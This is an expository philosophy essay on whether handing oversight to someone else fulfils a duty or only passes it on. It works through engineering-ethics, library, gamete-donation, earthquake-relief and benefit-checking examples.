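# Does delegating oversight discharge a responsibility or only pass it to someone else?

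## What it means to hold, fulfil, delegate and transfer a responsibility

Delegated oversight means having someone else carry out a check for which one is responsible. A house buyer hires a surveyor, a publisher hires a fact-checker, and a software company may have one AI model review code that another model wrote. This is often sensible, because the person responsible is not the one best able to check. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the person who delegates has then done what they owed, passed the duty to someone else, or kept it. The question is difficult partly because "responsibility" and "transfer" each have more than one meaning.

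### Dan Dorset's last two units

In *Question of Delegating Responsibilities*, a teaching case from engineering ethics (Pritchard, 1992), the equipment maker Rancott sends an engineer, Dan Dorset, to supervise the installation of ten identical units at a client firm, Boulding. By mid-morning on the 12th, Dan and a Boulding engineer, Jerry Taft, have installed eight. The other two have not arrived and may take two more days, and Dan's skiing holiday starts on the 13th. Jerry offers to finish without him. Dan is confident that Jerry could supervise the remaining installations as well as he could himself.

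For years Rancott relied on clients to follow its written directions. After several accidents turned out to result from faulty installation, it began sending one of its own engineers, such as Dan, to every site, although neither law nor contract requires it to. In one version of the case, Dan phones his chief engineer, Ed Addison. Addison will neither approve nor forbid his leaving, and tells him only to make sure the installation is done properly.

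Joseph Ellin, Ted Lockhart and Kenneth L. Carper each published a *Commentary on "Question of Delegating Responsibilities"*. For different reasons, all three think Dan should stay at Boulding rather than leave for his holiday on his own authority, and none thinks Jerry's competence settles the matter.

Ellin thinks Dan needs Rancott's permission. He accepts that Jerry is able and that Rancott could make an exception to its own policy, since the supervisor "doesn't necessarily have to be Dan". But that decision belongs to Rancott, and an employee cannot leave an assignment because he expects nothing to go wrong. Lockhart gives permission much less weight. He thinks Addison's approval would not change Dan's obligations, which concern the safety of the people who will use the equipment. Jerry has helped with eight installations and may not know what can go wrong in others, and two engineers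 who check each other's work catch lapses that either would miss alone. Lockhart would allow an exception only if Dan is firmly convinced that the policy is needlessly cautious. Carper also puts public safety first, but he thinks an order can change who is responsible. In a variation where Dan is called away by a second Rancott job instead of a holiday, Carper advises him to insist on official orders, because these would transfer responsibility to Addison.

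These are reasoned opinions about an invented case, and they conflict on whether a superior's approval would make any moral difference. Lockhart's argument about the second engineer is perhaps stronger than he makes it. If Dan leaves, Jerry does not simply take over as supervisor, because the client is then installing the equipment with nobody from Rancott present, which is the arrangement that preceded the accidents. Jerry is enough if Rancott wanted an able engineer on the site, but not if it wanted a second one who was independent of the client.

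### Looking forward and looking back

On the 12th nothing has gone wrong, but Dan already has a forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what he must see to. Backward-looking responsibility concerns what a person answers for once something has happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* calls these "prospective" and "retrospective" responsibility. It explains the usual link between them with the example of a ship's captain, who must keep the ship safe and whom others therefore hold responsible for a wreck.

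A bad decision can also have a good result. Suppose Dan goes skiing and the last two units work perfectly. No one is injured, but Ellin and Carper both hold that a lucky result cannot justify a bad decision. Ellin would judge Dan by the risk he took, but allows that punishment, which he regards as closer to law than to ethics, may reasonably depend on what happened.

Adams (2014) argues in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that a person who has done nothing wrong can still have something to answer for. His example is a building contractor who has agreed to finish a college dormitory by August 15. The contractor acts prudently but misses the date because an improbable run of strikes, accidents and bad weather hits his suppliers and subcontractors. Adams thinks the contractor owes the college an apology and an explanation, and perhaps a financial penalty, though he is not at fault. The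 other firms share in the risks of their own parts of the work, but the contractor answers for the whole because he chose them and only he could coordinate the project. His responsibility here is answerability, which means that others may rightly ask him to explain and justify what happened, whether or not he is to blame.

Adams rejects the objection that, because outcomes depend on luck, people should answer only for their own efforts. People need to count on one another for results, Adams argues, and "I'll do the best I can" is "not more than half a promise". This argument is most convincing for a contractor, who had a free hand in running the project and stood to profit from it. It is less obviously right for duties that did not arise from a bargain, although Adams extends it to parents, arguing that children need them.

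Dan's duty and the contractor's are special responsibilities, which fall on a particular agent because of a role, a promise, a relationship or something the agent did. Adams discusses several of these sources, including contracts, dangerous activities such as driving, and family membership. General duties, by contrast, fall on everyone. If Dan hears on the ski slope that one of the units is about to injure somebody, he ought to warn Boulding, but so ought anyone else who hears it, and no handover could relieve him of that duty. The dispute over delegation is about the duty Dan has as the engineer Rancott sent.

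### Transfer and delegation

In *Family Ties*, the philosopher Reuven Brandt uses the example of a student government to distinguish two kinds of handover. Jamie is in charge of communications and Bill of internal affairs. The student government reassigns the weekly newsletter from Jamie's post to Bill's. Bill then asks a friend to produce the next issue so that he can have a long weekend off.

On Brandt's account, the student government transferred responsibility for the newsletter from Jamie to Bill, and a person whose responsibility has been transferred keeps none of it. Bill only delegated the writing to his friend, so he still has to make sure that it gets done. If the friend backs out at the last minute, Bill must write the issue himself or find somebody else to do it. Jamie doesn't have to do anything beyond what any board member might do when the newsletter is in trouble.

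The example gives a test for any handover. The handover is a delegation if the duty comes back to the person who handed it over when the recipient drops out, and a transfer if it does not. (Strictly, Bill's duty never left him, and only the work comes back.) Suppose that Dan leaves without telling Rancott, and Jerry falls ill before the units arrive. Dan must return, or at least tell Rancott that nobody is supervising, so he had at most delegated. If Rancott had assigned another of its engineers to the site and released Dan, then Rancott, not Dan, would have to respond if that engineer fell ill.

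The test has to concern only the special responsibility, since Jamie might still help, as any other board member might. It shows whether a responsibility has been transferred, but not what makes a transfer valid. Brandt uses a second example to address that. Mary borrows a library book and agrees to repair John's bicycle if he returns the book for her. John loses the book on the way, and Mary refuses to pay for it, arguing that the responsibility is now his. Brandt finds her refusal unreasonable. Mary may have a claim against John, but their arrangement cannot cancel what she owes the library.

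This case differs from the newsletter case in who made the change. The student government had assigned the task and could assign it again, whereas the library agreed to nothing. Ellin sees Dan's case the same way, with Rancott in the library's position. Adams similarly observes that his contractor is in charge of the dormitory only because the college also accepted him in that role. A side agreement with a subcontractor would not undo that acceptance. These cases suggest that transferring a duty normally requires the consent of whoever it is owed to, or of a body with authority over it. On Lockhart's position, consent may not be enough, because Rancott can release Dan from what he owes Rancott, but the people who will use the equipment have not released anyone.

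### Duties to act and responsibilities for results

How far a person can hand something over also depends on what they had to do. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, which reprints a paper of 1986, distinguishes duties, which prescribe actions, from responsibilities, which prescribe results. Both have the form "A ought to see to it that X", where A is an agent. In a duty, X is that A does or refrains from a specific action. In a responsibility, X is a state of affairs, described without mentioning any specific action by A. The description may mention someone else's action, as when a military commander must see to it that the troops attack as instructed, and Goodin calls these "supervisory responsibilities". More often it mentions no action at all, as when A must see to it that "the dog is fed". A may feed the dog, B may feed it, or the dog may find food in a neighbour's dustbin.

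A person with a responsibility in this sense may therefore choose the means. When only one means is available, the responsibility looks just like a duty to take it. But according to Goodin, someone who must do something only because it is currently the only way to achieve a result does nothing wrong by looking for another way. If the action itself were the duty, looking for another way would be an attempt to evade it. Dan's search for a substitute can be read as good management or as an excuse, depending on whether Rancott assigned him a result or an action.

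A responsibility for results leaves A free to choose the means but still makes demands on A. According to Goodin, "seeing to it" that X happens requires at least that A be satisfied that some process is at work that will bring X about, check from time to time that it is still working as expected, and alter or replace it when it no longer seems likely to succeed. An agent who neglects all this is irresponsible even if X comes about by luck. If a dog's stomach is already full, its owner has nothing left to do, but an owner who never looked to see whether the dog was hungry cannot claim to have discharged the responsibility. In such a case the responsibility dissolves, meaning that it lapses because something other than its holder's efforts achieved its goal.

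Goodin's three requirements are a good first account of the residual duty, or what a delegator still owes after delegating. They also apply to Ed Addison, who delegates to Dan. "I've done my part," he tells him. "The rest is your job." Yet Addison would rather not know whether Dan stays, so he cannot be satisfied that anyone is supervising the installation. All three commentators criticise him for this.

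Goodin allows A a choice of methods here too, so A can to some extent hand over the residual duty as well, by appointing a second person to watch the first. But A is still the one who has to be satisfied, and needs some reason to trust the chain of checkers, however long it is.

The two notions also differ in whether they allow partial fulfilment. A person has either performed a required action, such as signing an inspection form, or has not, whereas a result can be more or less complete. Some results, such as keeping every future user of a machine from harm, are ideals that nobody can fully reach, and Goodin holds that a person can discharge a responsibility for such an ideal only to some extent. It would be odd to expect a delegator to discharge that responsibility fully by delegating it when no one could do so in person.

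### What an oversight duty may require

Goodin uses "duty" more narrowly than most people, who would also call a responsibility for a result a duty. In the wider sense, a duty of oversight may require its holder to do any of three things: check in person, ensure that someone checks well, or arrange competently for a check. Arranging competently means choosing a suitable reviewer (the person or model that does the checking), telling the reviewer what to look for, and taking reasonable steps to monitor the arrangement. Neither Goodin nor the other authors discussed so far divide oversight duties this way. The division is meant for comparing cases, and an actual duty may combine its parts.

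Suppose Dan leaves, Jerry installs the ninth unit badly, and someone is hurt. If Dan had to check in person, he failed when he drove away, and would have failed even if Jerry had done perfect work. If he had to see to it that someone checked well, he failed when the bad installation went unnoticed, even if Jerry was a sensible choice. If he only had to arrange competently for a check, he may not have failed, provided Jerry was a reasonable choice and Dan did not forget about the job.

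The case supports more than one reading of Dan's responsibility. Addison's instruction to make sure that the units go in properly specifies a result, while the papers Dan must sign verify an action, that he supervised the installations. In one variation he proposes to stop at Boulding on his way home, look the units over and sign then, although he could not inspect every point without dismantling them. That visit might count towards a duty to arrange competently for a check. But it could not make it true that he supervised the installations, and Ellin and Lockhart both call signing the papers dishonest.

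### Moving the work and moving the duty

Saying that someone has "transferred" or "passed on" a responsibility can mean that another agent now does the work, or that another agent now has the duty. The work and the duty often pass to the same agent, but they can go to different ones. When Carper says that official orders would transfer responsibility to Addison, he means that Addison would have the duty, although Jerry would do the work.

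The ambiguity is present in technical writing as well. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, offer a formal account of responsibility among software agents. In a slightly simplified notation, S(x, A) means that agent x is responsible for achieving the state A. When x delegates A to y, the result is S(x, S(y, A)): x is responsible for y's being responsible for A. Two conclusions follow from this formula in their system:

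- S(y, A), so the delegate is responsible for A;
- S(x, A), so the delegator is responsible for A too.

Norman and Reed base the second on an old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. They describe delegation as a transfer of responsibility, yet the first agent still has it afterwards, so in Brandt's vocabulary no transfer took place. Their formulas also do not determine who owes what after a failure. Theirs is a logic of successful action, in which S(x, A) implies that A has come about, so it cannot directly represent a delegate who drops out.

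The cost of harm is a third thing that can be transferred. Adams notes that car owners who buy liability insurance pay a company to take over a major part of their risk, and he thinks responsible people ought to do this. Carper complains about engineers who write contracts that shift responsibilities to others and buy more insurance, as if that met their obligation to the public. These views are compatible, because insurance compensates people after an accident and Adams does not suggest that it excuses anyone from driving carefully.

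Even a genuine transfer of a duty does not fulfil it. When the student government gave the newsletter to Bill, nobody had yet written the next issue. Jamie owed nothing more only because the student government had released Jamie from the task, and the transfer remains valid even if Bill never publishes anything. Jamie would also no longer have the duty after doing the job, so no longer having a duty does not mean having fulfilled it. Discharging a duty here means satisfying it so that nothing more is owed under it, which release alone does not do.

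Whether a handover can discharge a duty depends largely on which of the three requirements the duty contains. It cannot discharge a duty to check in person. If the duty is to see to it that someone checks well, the handover is at best a first step, and the duty is not discharged until that check has been done. If the duty is to arrange competently for a check, handing the work to someone better able to achieve the duty's purpose may be most of what the duty demands. Much therefore depends on how one describes the duty. According to *Rethinking the moral permissibility of gamete donation*, the dominant view of sperm and egg donors is that they owe the child adequate provision but do not necessarily have to raise the child themselves, and can therefore transfer the obligation to others. Brandt, who devised the newsletter example with donors in mind, doubts that they can transfer it.

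## Gamete donors and the duties they hand to other parents

Brandt's doubts are part of a long dispute about gamete donation, where a man provides sperm or a woman provides eggs so that others, the intended parents, can have a child. Many jurisdictions recognise the intended parents as the legal parents from the start, and the donor owes no child maintenance. Whether the donor has moral responsibilities to the child is less settled. Brandt compares the donor with a man whose contraception fails during a one-night stand. Most people think this man has responsibilities to the child, although he never meant to become a father. A donor also acts freely, and does so in order to create a child, so it is hard to explain why a donor should owe less.

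If donors can transfer whatever parental duties they acquire, nobody has to settle how they acquired them. Some philosophers think donors acquire no such duties. Joseph Millum, whose view is discussed in *Conceiving People* (Groll 2021), holds that people take on parental duties through acts that their society treats as taking them on, and that donating is not such an act. *The Risk of a Lifetime* (Weinberg 2015) defends the opposite view, the Hazmat Theory, which treats gametes as hazardous material, like a pet lion. A lion's owner is liable for the damage it does, however careful the owner was. Similarly, people who choose to put their gametes to use are responsible for the child who results. The dispute about transfer matters only if something like Weinberg's view is right.

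### The case for transfer

Onora O'Neill, Tim Bayne, Giuliana Fuscaldo and David Benatar all hold that parental responsibilities are at least sometimes transferable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation and Sale of Human Eggs and Sperm* (2017). Defenders of this view point out that parents leave their children with nannies, send them to school and take them to doctors, and that nobody objects to these people doing part of what parents must do for the child, as long as they are competent. The defenders argue that if parents may hand over some of their tasks, a donor may hand over all of them permanently, provided the donor has reason to believe that the recipients will do an adequate job.

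This argument assumes that parents have a responsibility for a result, in Goodin's sense, which is that the child has good care. But philosophers disagree about this, as Baron (2020) points out in *A lost cause?*. Some think parents need only ensure a certain standard of care, whoever provides it, while others think the responsibility includes nurture and emotional support, which parents may have to give in person.

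Benatar (1999), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Bringing into Being*, criticises the overwhelming majority of donors for how they treat the decision to bring a child into existence. A typical donor does not know who will raise the child or what those people are like. Benatar calls handing over responsibility this way "far too cavalier" (quoted in Groll), though he concedes that donating to a friend or relative may be different. This complaint makes him hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists him among those who think responsibility can be transferred, while Groll lists him among those who think transferring it is not easy.

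Groll replies that donors need not know the recipients, so long as they use a system that reliably selects adequate parents. It would be unreasonable to ask donors to be certain that the recipients will be good parents, since couples who conceive naturally cannot be certain that they will be either. Groll cites Susan Golombok's summary of the research as evidence that donors have no special reason to worry. The summary includes a European study of 111 families with children aged 4 to 8 conceived through donor insemination. Parenting quality in these families was similar to that in IVF families and better than in families who had conceived naturally.

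That study is about how donor families turn out, not whether anyone chose the parents well. It gives a donor some reason to be optimistic about recipients in general, but no reason to trust a clinic that never turns anyone away. Weinberg says that people who buy gametes are not screened at all, whereas people who want to adopt face high standards. Groll accepts that some American companies are poor intermediaries, but treats this as a fault in particular systems that better rules could correct. This seems right as an answer to the claim that donors can never hand over their duties responsibly, but it does not help a donor who is dealing with one of those companies now.

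### Brandt's two replies

Brandt (2017), in *The transfer and delegation of responsibilities for genetic offspring in gamete provision*, denies that donors can transfer their responsibilities to the intended parents. His first reply is that the everyday examples are all delegations, like Bill's arrangement with his friend over the newsletter. If a boarding school does not give a child adequate meals, parents who find out must take the child away and arrange something better, so the duty to see that the child eats properly was theirs all along. The same is true of babysitters and teachers. Parents who hire a nanny remain responsible throughout, so a donor who leaves for good is doing something different in kind.

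As Brandt acknowledges, this removes a reason to believe that duties can be transferred but doesn't show that they can't be. It also makes the comparison with schools count against the people who use it. If donating were a larger version of sending a child to school, donors would have to find out how the child was doing and step in when things went wrong, which most of them expect not to do.

The second reply relies on the library book that Mary borrowed and John lost. One can set it out in four steps:

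1. Parents owe their duties to the child, and not to the other adults involved.
2. People cannot cancel what they owe to one party by making an agreement with another.
3. The donor makes an agreement with the intended parents or a clinic, and the child has no part in it.
4. The agreement therefore leaves the donor's duties to the child, if the donor has any, where they were.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which the library example supports well. Defenders of transfer could reject the first step, but few would want to claim that parents owe the care of a child only to each other or to the state.

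### When the library agrees

Suppose that Mary and John go to the library together, and the librarian takes the loan off Mary's card and puts it on John's. If John then loses the book, the library should ask John to pay. Mary owes nothing, although she has taken no better care of the book than before. So a duty to look after a borrowed book can pass from one person to another if the library agrees. (Its agreement would also have to be informed. If Mary had concealed that John loses every book he borrows, the library could reasonably come back to her.)

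A child cannot consent as the librarian did, because the child does not exist at the time of donation and cannot agree to anything for years after birth. Donor-conceived adults may approve of what the donor did, but by then most of the care they needed as children is in the past. Somebody else would have to consent on the child's behalf, and the obvious candidate is the state, which already decides who the legal parents are. It is less clear that a legislature has authority over what a donor morally owes a child, in the way that the student government had authority over the newsletter. We expect those who act for children to give up a child's claim only in return for something at least as good, and a law that releases all donors in advance gives up that claim without considering the particular child or recipients.

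Groll avoids the problem of consent by moving the transfer earlier. He provisionally accepts the Hazmat Theory, but argues that nobody can have parental responsibility before there is a child to be responsible to. Donating gives the donor only a *prospective* responsibility, which will become an actual one unless something intervenes. If the donor transfers it to the intended parents before conception, they become responsible when the child comes to exist, and the donor never has actual parental responsibility. In the library example, it is as if John had borrowed the book on his own card from the beginning.

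The example can also be adapted to support the other side. Mary and John might agree on Monday that John will answer for a book, and Mary might borrow it on her own card on Tuesday. Mary still owes the library, even though the agreement came first. The donor seems to be in Mary's position on Weinberg's theory, since responsibility comes from putting one's own gametes to use, whatever the adults have agreed. Groll answers that the donor owes the child nothing before conception, because the donor could still avoid the duty by not creating anyone. That may explain why the agreement wrongs nobody when the adults make it, but it does not explain why the agreement should bind the child later.

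### Is adoption a transfer?

Adoption looks like the clearest example of a complete transfer, and Groll treats it as one. The birth parents are responsible for the child at first, and the adoptive parents are afterwards. But if the duty would return to the birth parents when the adoptive parents died or gave up, then by the test from the newsletter example, the birth parents had only delegated it.

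In *Rethinking the moral permissibility of gamete donation*, Melissa Moschella argues that parental obligations are non-transferable. She thinks that even adoption does not, strictly speaking, transfer them. The birth parents leave their obligations unfulfilled, and other people volunteer to meet the child's needs. She imagines teenage parents who cannot raise their child and give it up through a closed adoption. If one of them later became extremely rich, she thinks that parent would have some obligation to use the money for the child's benefit, if this was possible and no weightier obligation stood in the way. If she is right about the rich parent, adoption leaves birth parents with a residual duty to their child.

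Weinberg allows that people often transfer parental responsibility through adoption, but thinks adoption is a poor model for donation. Adoption usually helps an existing child whose parents cannot or will not care for it, while a donor helps to conceive a child in order to hand it over. In *Family History*, the philosopher David Velleman makes a similar point: an existing child needs a parent, and the reasons against leaving it with its biological parents can outweigh the value of biological ties. Weinberg also asks what a donor transfers when the only recipient is the mother. She is already fully responsible for her child, so the donor appears to have abandoned a responsibility rather than passed it on. Groll compares the donor to one of three people jointly responsible for a property who leaves it to the other two. The comparison shows how such a handover is possible, but the child still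 has one fewer person responsible for its care. Lockhart had the same worry about leaving one engineer at Boulding where there had been two.

Adoption therefore only partly supports the case for transfer. It suggests that new parents can take over a child's daily care completely, especially when somebody vets them on the child's behalf. But Moschella and Groll disagree about whether the birth parents then still owe anything, so neither can use adoption to settle that question.

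In the thesis *Gamete Provision and Moral Responsibility*, Brandt argues that donors are not parents but must ensure that their biological offspring have a reasonable chance of a desirable life. They can delegate this duty, but delegating it does not release them from it. If neither the recipients nor anyone else can care for the child, the donor must help with money or parenting, whichever would serve the child better. Brandt thinks the state could reasonably require limited child support. Most donors will have to do little, because they are last in line to help. But they have to be able to learn that the child needs them, which they cannot do if they have arranged never to hear of it.

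Lindsey Porter extends a standby duty of this kind to everyone who helps cause a child's existence, including IVF technicians. Baron finds this too demanding, because few people think technicians must ensure the child's care after their work is done. The objection is weaker against Brandt, who holds that donors have the duty because they freely and intentionally acted to bring the child about. But technicians and doctors also act freely and intend a child to result, so he needs a way to distinguish them from donors.

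### Duties that only one person can fulfil

Weinberg's argument against transfer rests on children's need for love, not on consent. The people responsible for a child must provide what it needs, and she holds that nobody can meet a duty to love someone by finding a substitute. A husband whose wife now uses a wheelchair cannot keep his marriage vows by saying that he no longer loves her but that his friend Sally is willing to. Telling someone else "Here, you love this baby" sounds much the same to Weinberg.

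She extends the point from love to other work, where she thinks whether people can delegate a task depends on whether different people do it in very different ways. At a birthday party, it can matter who bakes the cake but not who brings the napkins. A comedian who has agreed to perform cannot send another comedian, and someone responsible for teaching a class has to teach it, not just make sure that somebody does. Parents are permitted to hire a nanny because this leaves their own relationship with the child intact.

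Moschella agrees with Weinberg's conclusion but identifies a gap in the argument. The argument shows that the child needs love, and perhaps that the donor is initially responsible for providing it, but not that the love has to be the donor's. If somebody else's love would do, the donor could discharge the responsibility by making sure that others will love the child. The marriage example does not fill this gap, because the husband promised his wife his own love and the donor promised the child nothing. Weinberg's test for delegation also seems too broad. Surgeons differ a good deal in how they operate, yet a patient may be glad when a better one takes over. Differences between people matter when the person owed the duty has reason to want it carried out in a particular person's way, beyond wanting it done well.

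Moschella tries to show that the donor's own love matters. In an essay for the online journal Public Discourse (2014), she argues that because our bodies are part of who we are, the genetic tie between parent and child is a personal relationship even if they never meet. She considers it the child's closest relationship, since a child of different parents would have been a different person. On her view, the duty to provide a benefit grows stronger as the relationship gets closer and the benefit more important. Biological parents therefore owe their children a love that takes priority over most other commitments, and Moschella thinks they can almost never give it without raising the child themselves.

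Moschella makes an exception for parents who are genuinely incompetent, when the child, once mature, could understand that they did not give it up for lack of love. But she does not think this excuses people who conceive a child knowing that they will not raise it. In her example, a couple named Amanda and Arnold need money and join a paid fertility study. They foresee that Amanda will probably become pregnant, and plan to give the baby up for adoption because they could not afford to keep it. Moschella expects readers to condemn them, and regards what gamete donors do as morally equivalent.

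Amanda and Arnold conceive before anyone has undertaken to raise the child, whereas in donor conception the intended parents have usually sought the child out. Someone who thinks parents owe adequate provision can therefore condemn the couple and excuse the donor. Moschella would not accept this, because she objects to the absence of the biological parents, however good the substitutes are. Her objection depends on whether a genetic tie is a personal relationship that creates duties of its own. She cites a survey in which 48 percent of donor offspring, compared with 19 percent of adopted adults, agreed that seeing friends with their biological parents made them sad. Golombok's evidence about good parenting does not contradict this, because people may have been raised well and still feel a loss. But that feeling does not establish that the donor had a duty to prevent it by raising them.

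Weinberg and Moschella both allow people to hand over a duty they are incapable of fulfilling, but not merely because someone else would fulfill it better. An ordinary, capable parent still has a personal duty even if another couple would be excellent parents.

### People who act for someone else

Hanna (2019), in *Causal parenthood and the ethics of gamete donation*, considers whether donors have the duty at all. If causing a child to exist makes someone responsible for it, fertility doctors should be responsible too, because they often perform the last step before conception and have more control over it than the donor does. Almost nobody accepts that doctors have this responsibility, so anyone who bases parental duties on causation needs a principled reason for exempting them.

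According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reason Hanna finds most promising is that people do not acquire the duty if they act for someone else in something like an employee's role and have reasonable assurance that the employer will see to any obligations their actions create. For example, if an employee's assigned work produces pollution and her employer breaks a promise to deal with it, she has no special responsibility to clean it up herself. Donors similarly provide a service to the intended parents, so a theorist who excuses the doctor must also excuse the donor.

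On this account the duty never falls on the donor, so there is no transfer for Brandt to object to and nobody's consent is necessary. But it is unclear whether donors meet Hanna's two conditions. Someone who sells sperm to a bank does not obviously work for parents he will never meet, and a bank that screens nobody provides little assurance, which brings back Benatar's complaint. The assurance also has to last. If the employee discovers that her employer has never cleaned anything up, she can hardly keep relying on the promise while she produces more waste.

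Baron objects that causal theorists who excuse some people because of facts other than causation, such as their intentions, no longer have a purely causal theory. Employment appears to be such a fact. The objection need not trouble Hanna, because according to Groll he does not accept the causal theory.

### Checks for people outside the arrangement

Suppose a city uses software to decide applications for housing benefit, and an official must check the decisions before the letters go out. She hires a firm whose staff catch more errors than she does. If she owes the checking to the applicants, they are in the same position as the library, because their claims depend on the checking and they did not sign the contract with the firm.

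On the view that duties are transferable, she may hand over the whole task if she has good grounds for trusting the firm. Benatar's complaint would apply to her if she knew nothing about who does the checking, although on Groll's view a reliable system for approving such firms could replace personal knowledge. On Brandt's stricter argument, hiring the firm doesn't change what she owes the applicants, and if the firm stops checking, she has to notice and either do the work or find someone else. Unlike an unborn child, the applicants could agree to release her from this duty. But each could do so only for their own case, and people who need the money to pay their rent are not in a good position to refuse.

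On Weinberg's argument, the answer would depend on what the checking involves. Comparing each letter with a table of payments is like bringing the napkins, while judging whether someone's illness amounts to hardship is closer to baking the cake. The law sometimes requires lawyers who sign court filings to use their own judgment. If applicants have a similar claim to the official's own judgment, the firm's better record does not release her from that duty. Moschella's argument hardly applies, because it rests on a bodily tie that officials do not have with applicants. Hanna's exception could protect a clerk who runs the software on the city's assurance that someone will correct its mistakes, and perhaps the official too, if she had similar assurance. It could not protect the city, because the city is the employer that gives the assurance.

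## Earthquake victims and the duty passed to a more capable group

Brandt thinks that donors who leave a child to other people keep whatever duty they had before. By contrast, Collins and Lawford-Smith (2016) argue in *The Transfer of Duties* that a person who can do little alone may fulfil her duty by passing it, in the right way, to a group that can do more. They want to explain why states have duties, such as the duty to limit climate change, and their first example is a village.

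A hundred people live in an isolated and fairly poor community. An earthquake destroys everything that ten of them own and leaves most of the others unharmed. Nobody could have foreseen or prepared for it. According to most moral theories, each of the other ninety ought to do what they can for the victims, so long as the sacrifice is not out of proportion. Because they are poor too, none of them can help much alone, but together they could provide for the ten until the victims can support themselves again.

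### Tui's four steps

One of the ninety is called Tui. She can tell the others that she will help to set up a capable group if she has reason to believe that they will too, and then do so if they respond. On Collins and Lawford-Smith's account, she discharges her duty to the victims in four steps:

1. She does what she can, at a proportionate cost, to bring about a group that is able to help them.
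2. She wills that the group help them on her behalf.
3. She tells the group that she wills this.
4. She does what she can, again at a proportionate cost, to reach a reasonable belief that the group will in fact help them on her behalf.

The first step may require a new organisation, but Tui might instead join or reform an existing one, or just check that a group she already belongs to is doing the work. In the example, the villagers set up a board of five that decides by consensus and agree to let its decisions guide their own. The board then assigns roles, such as housing two victims or baking ten loaves of bread.

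The second and third steps connect the group's work to Tui. If she approves of the board but never tells it so, it is not acting on her behalf, even if it claims to be. When the group is a state, telling it means taking part in politics, for instance by voting, protesting or signing a petition.

The fourth step resembles Goodin's requirement that a responsible person be satisfied that some process is at work, and it is the least clear of the four. Collins and Lawford-Smith write that Tui must reasonably believe the group will act, but the step itself only requires her to do what she can to reach that belief. Suppose she questions the board, argues with its members and offers to do their work for them, and by evening she can see that they will do nothing. She has done all she can to reach the belief, but she doesn't have it. It would be strange to say that she has passed her duty to people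 who she knows will not act, so it seems better to require the belief itself.

Taking the four steps does not necessarily end Tui's responsibility. The board will probably give her a role, and as a member of the group she then has a duty to use it to see to it that the victims get help. This duty can extend beyond the role itself. As well as baking his bread, another villager, Kea, may have to encourage others to do their jobs, and perhaps do their jobs for them if they fail.

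### What the group owes

Collins and Lawford-Smith admit that, strictly speaking, the group does not receive the duty Tui had. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so Tui's duty was only to do what one poor villager can. If ninety duties like hers passed to the group unchanged, it would have ninety small duties, none suited to what it can do. Instead, it acquires one new duty that fits its powers, to ensure that the victims have what they need to live on until they recover. The old and new duties have the same justification, the good of helping the victims, but they require different actions.

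In the student government, Bill took over the same weekly newsletter that Jamie had been producing. But in the earthquake case, Tui's duty ends because she has satisfied it, and the group acquires a different one. In Brandt's terms, this is hardly a transfer. The group might have had a duty to help anyway, simply because it was able to. Collins and Lawford-Smith accept this, and say that Tui's handover then gives the group a second sufficient reason. The handover also means that when the group succeeds or fails, it does so on her behalf.

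Suppose the official who hired a firm to check housing benefit letters could be expected to catch only as many errors as one person can in a working day. A firm with a large staff can catch more, so it may have a greater duty to the applicants. If it does, she should not accept an error rate from the firm that was excusable only because she was working alone.

### Discharged and dissolved duties

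Now suppose that the board looks after the victims while Tui stays at home, having formed no intention and told nobody anything. The victims have what they need, so she has nothing left to do for them. Collins and Lawford-Smith say that the group has dissolved her duty but she has not discharged it. Goodin's dog owner, whose dog found its own dinner, is in the same position.

A person can even contribute to the result without discharging the duty. In another of their examples, a man who doesn't believe in climate change pays a petrol tax only because he fears punishment. The tax is part of his state's effort to limit climate change, and the state means to act on his behalf. But he never asked it to, so the state has dissolved his duty without discharging it for him.

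Someone whose duty has dissolved may still owe something to whoever fulfilled it. If New Zealand took in every climate refugee from the Pacific island nations, other states would no longer have a duty to take them in, but they might have a duty to compensate New Zealand.

Suppose a colleague of the benefits official checks her letters without being asked. The official then has nothing left to check. The applicants have no reason to care how the letters came to be checked, but her manager does, because the official would have sent them out unread and there will be another batch next week.

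### When the group does nothing

Collins and Lawford-Smith hold that Tui discharges her original duty by taking all four steps, even if the board, which she had good reason to trust, never helps anyone. Their reason is that the duty only required her to take those steps. When she discovers the failure, she acquires a new duty.

This looks like delegation by the test from the newsletter example, and on Brandt's view the duty would have been hers all along. Whether the duty is old or new, she must now do what she can for ten people who are still homeless. If it was hers all along, it went unfulfilled in the days before she found out, even if she was not to blame. If it is new, she had done everything she owed up to then and has nothing to make up for.

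Someone might object that a duty that begins with discovery favours people who avoid discovering anything. Collins and Lawford-Smith can reply that nobody takes the four steps once and for all. They describe people as constantly "re-discharging" duties that they pass to a state, by continuing to will that it act for them and to tell it so, by keeping their belief in it reasonable, and by working for reform when that belief stops being reasonable. So when Tui discharges her duty on Monday, she has done only what she owed up to then.

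But they allow that keeping the belief reasonable may take very little, perhaps only following the political news or, where it is reasonable, simply trusting the state. Goodin is stricter, because he requires a responsible person to check from time to time. How much this difference matters probably depends on how long the arrangement lasts and what could go wrong. Tui can reasonably trust her neighbours for an afternoon without checking on them, but not for a whole winter without once making sure the victims have shelter.

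### Does a better-placed agent have to take over?

Tui turns to the group because it can do more than she can. According to Collins and Lawford-Smith, whether she must turn to it depends on her alternatives. If a group is the only way to help the victims, she can discharge her duty only by helping to form one. If a group would be the most efficient way, she may be morally required to use it. If she could help efficiently by herself, the group is one option among several.

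A more general argument for handing over responsibilities starts from Goodin's theory of vulnerability in *Protecting the Vulnerable*. According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, his central claim is that moral agents acquire special responsibilities to protect other people's interests "to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable" to the agents' choices or dependent on them. For Goodin, the duty falls on a particular person because that person is specially able to help. He applies this even to parents. In a passage quoted in *Parental Responsibility*, he writes that society decides who will look after a child, but that the responsibility itself comes from the child's vulnerability.

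If responsibility goes with the ability to protect, there is a case for saying that the benefits official not only may but should use the firm:

1. She owes the checking to the applicants, because a wrong letter could cost them their rent.
2. Someone who owes protection should provide it by the most effective means available at a reasonable cost.
3. The firm would catch more errors than she would, and at a reasonable cost.
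4. She should therefore have the firm do the checking.

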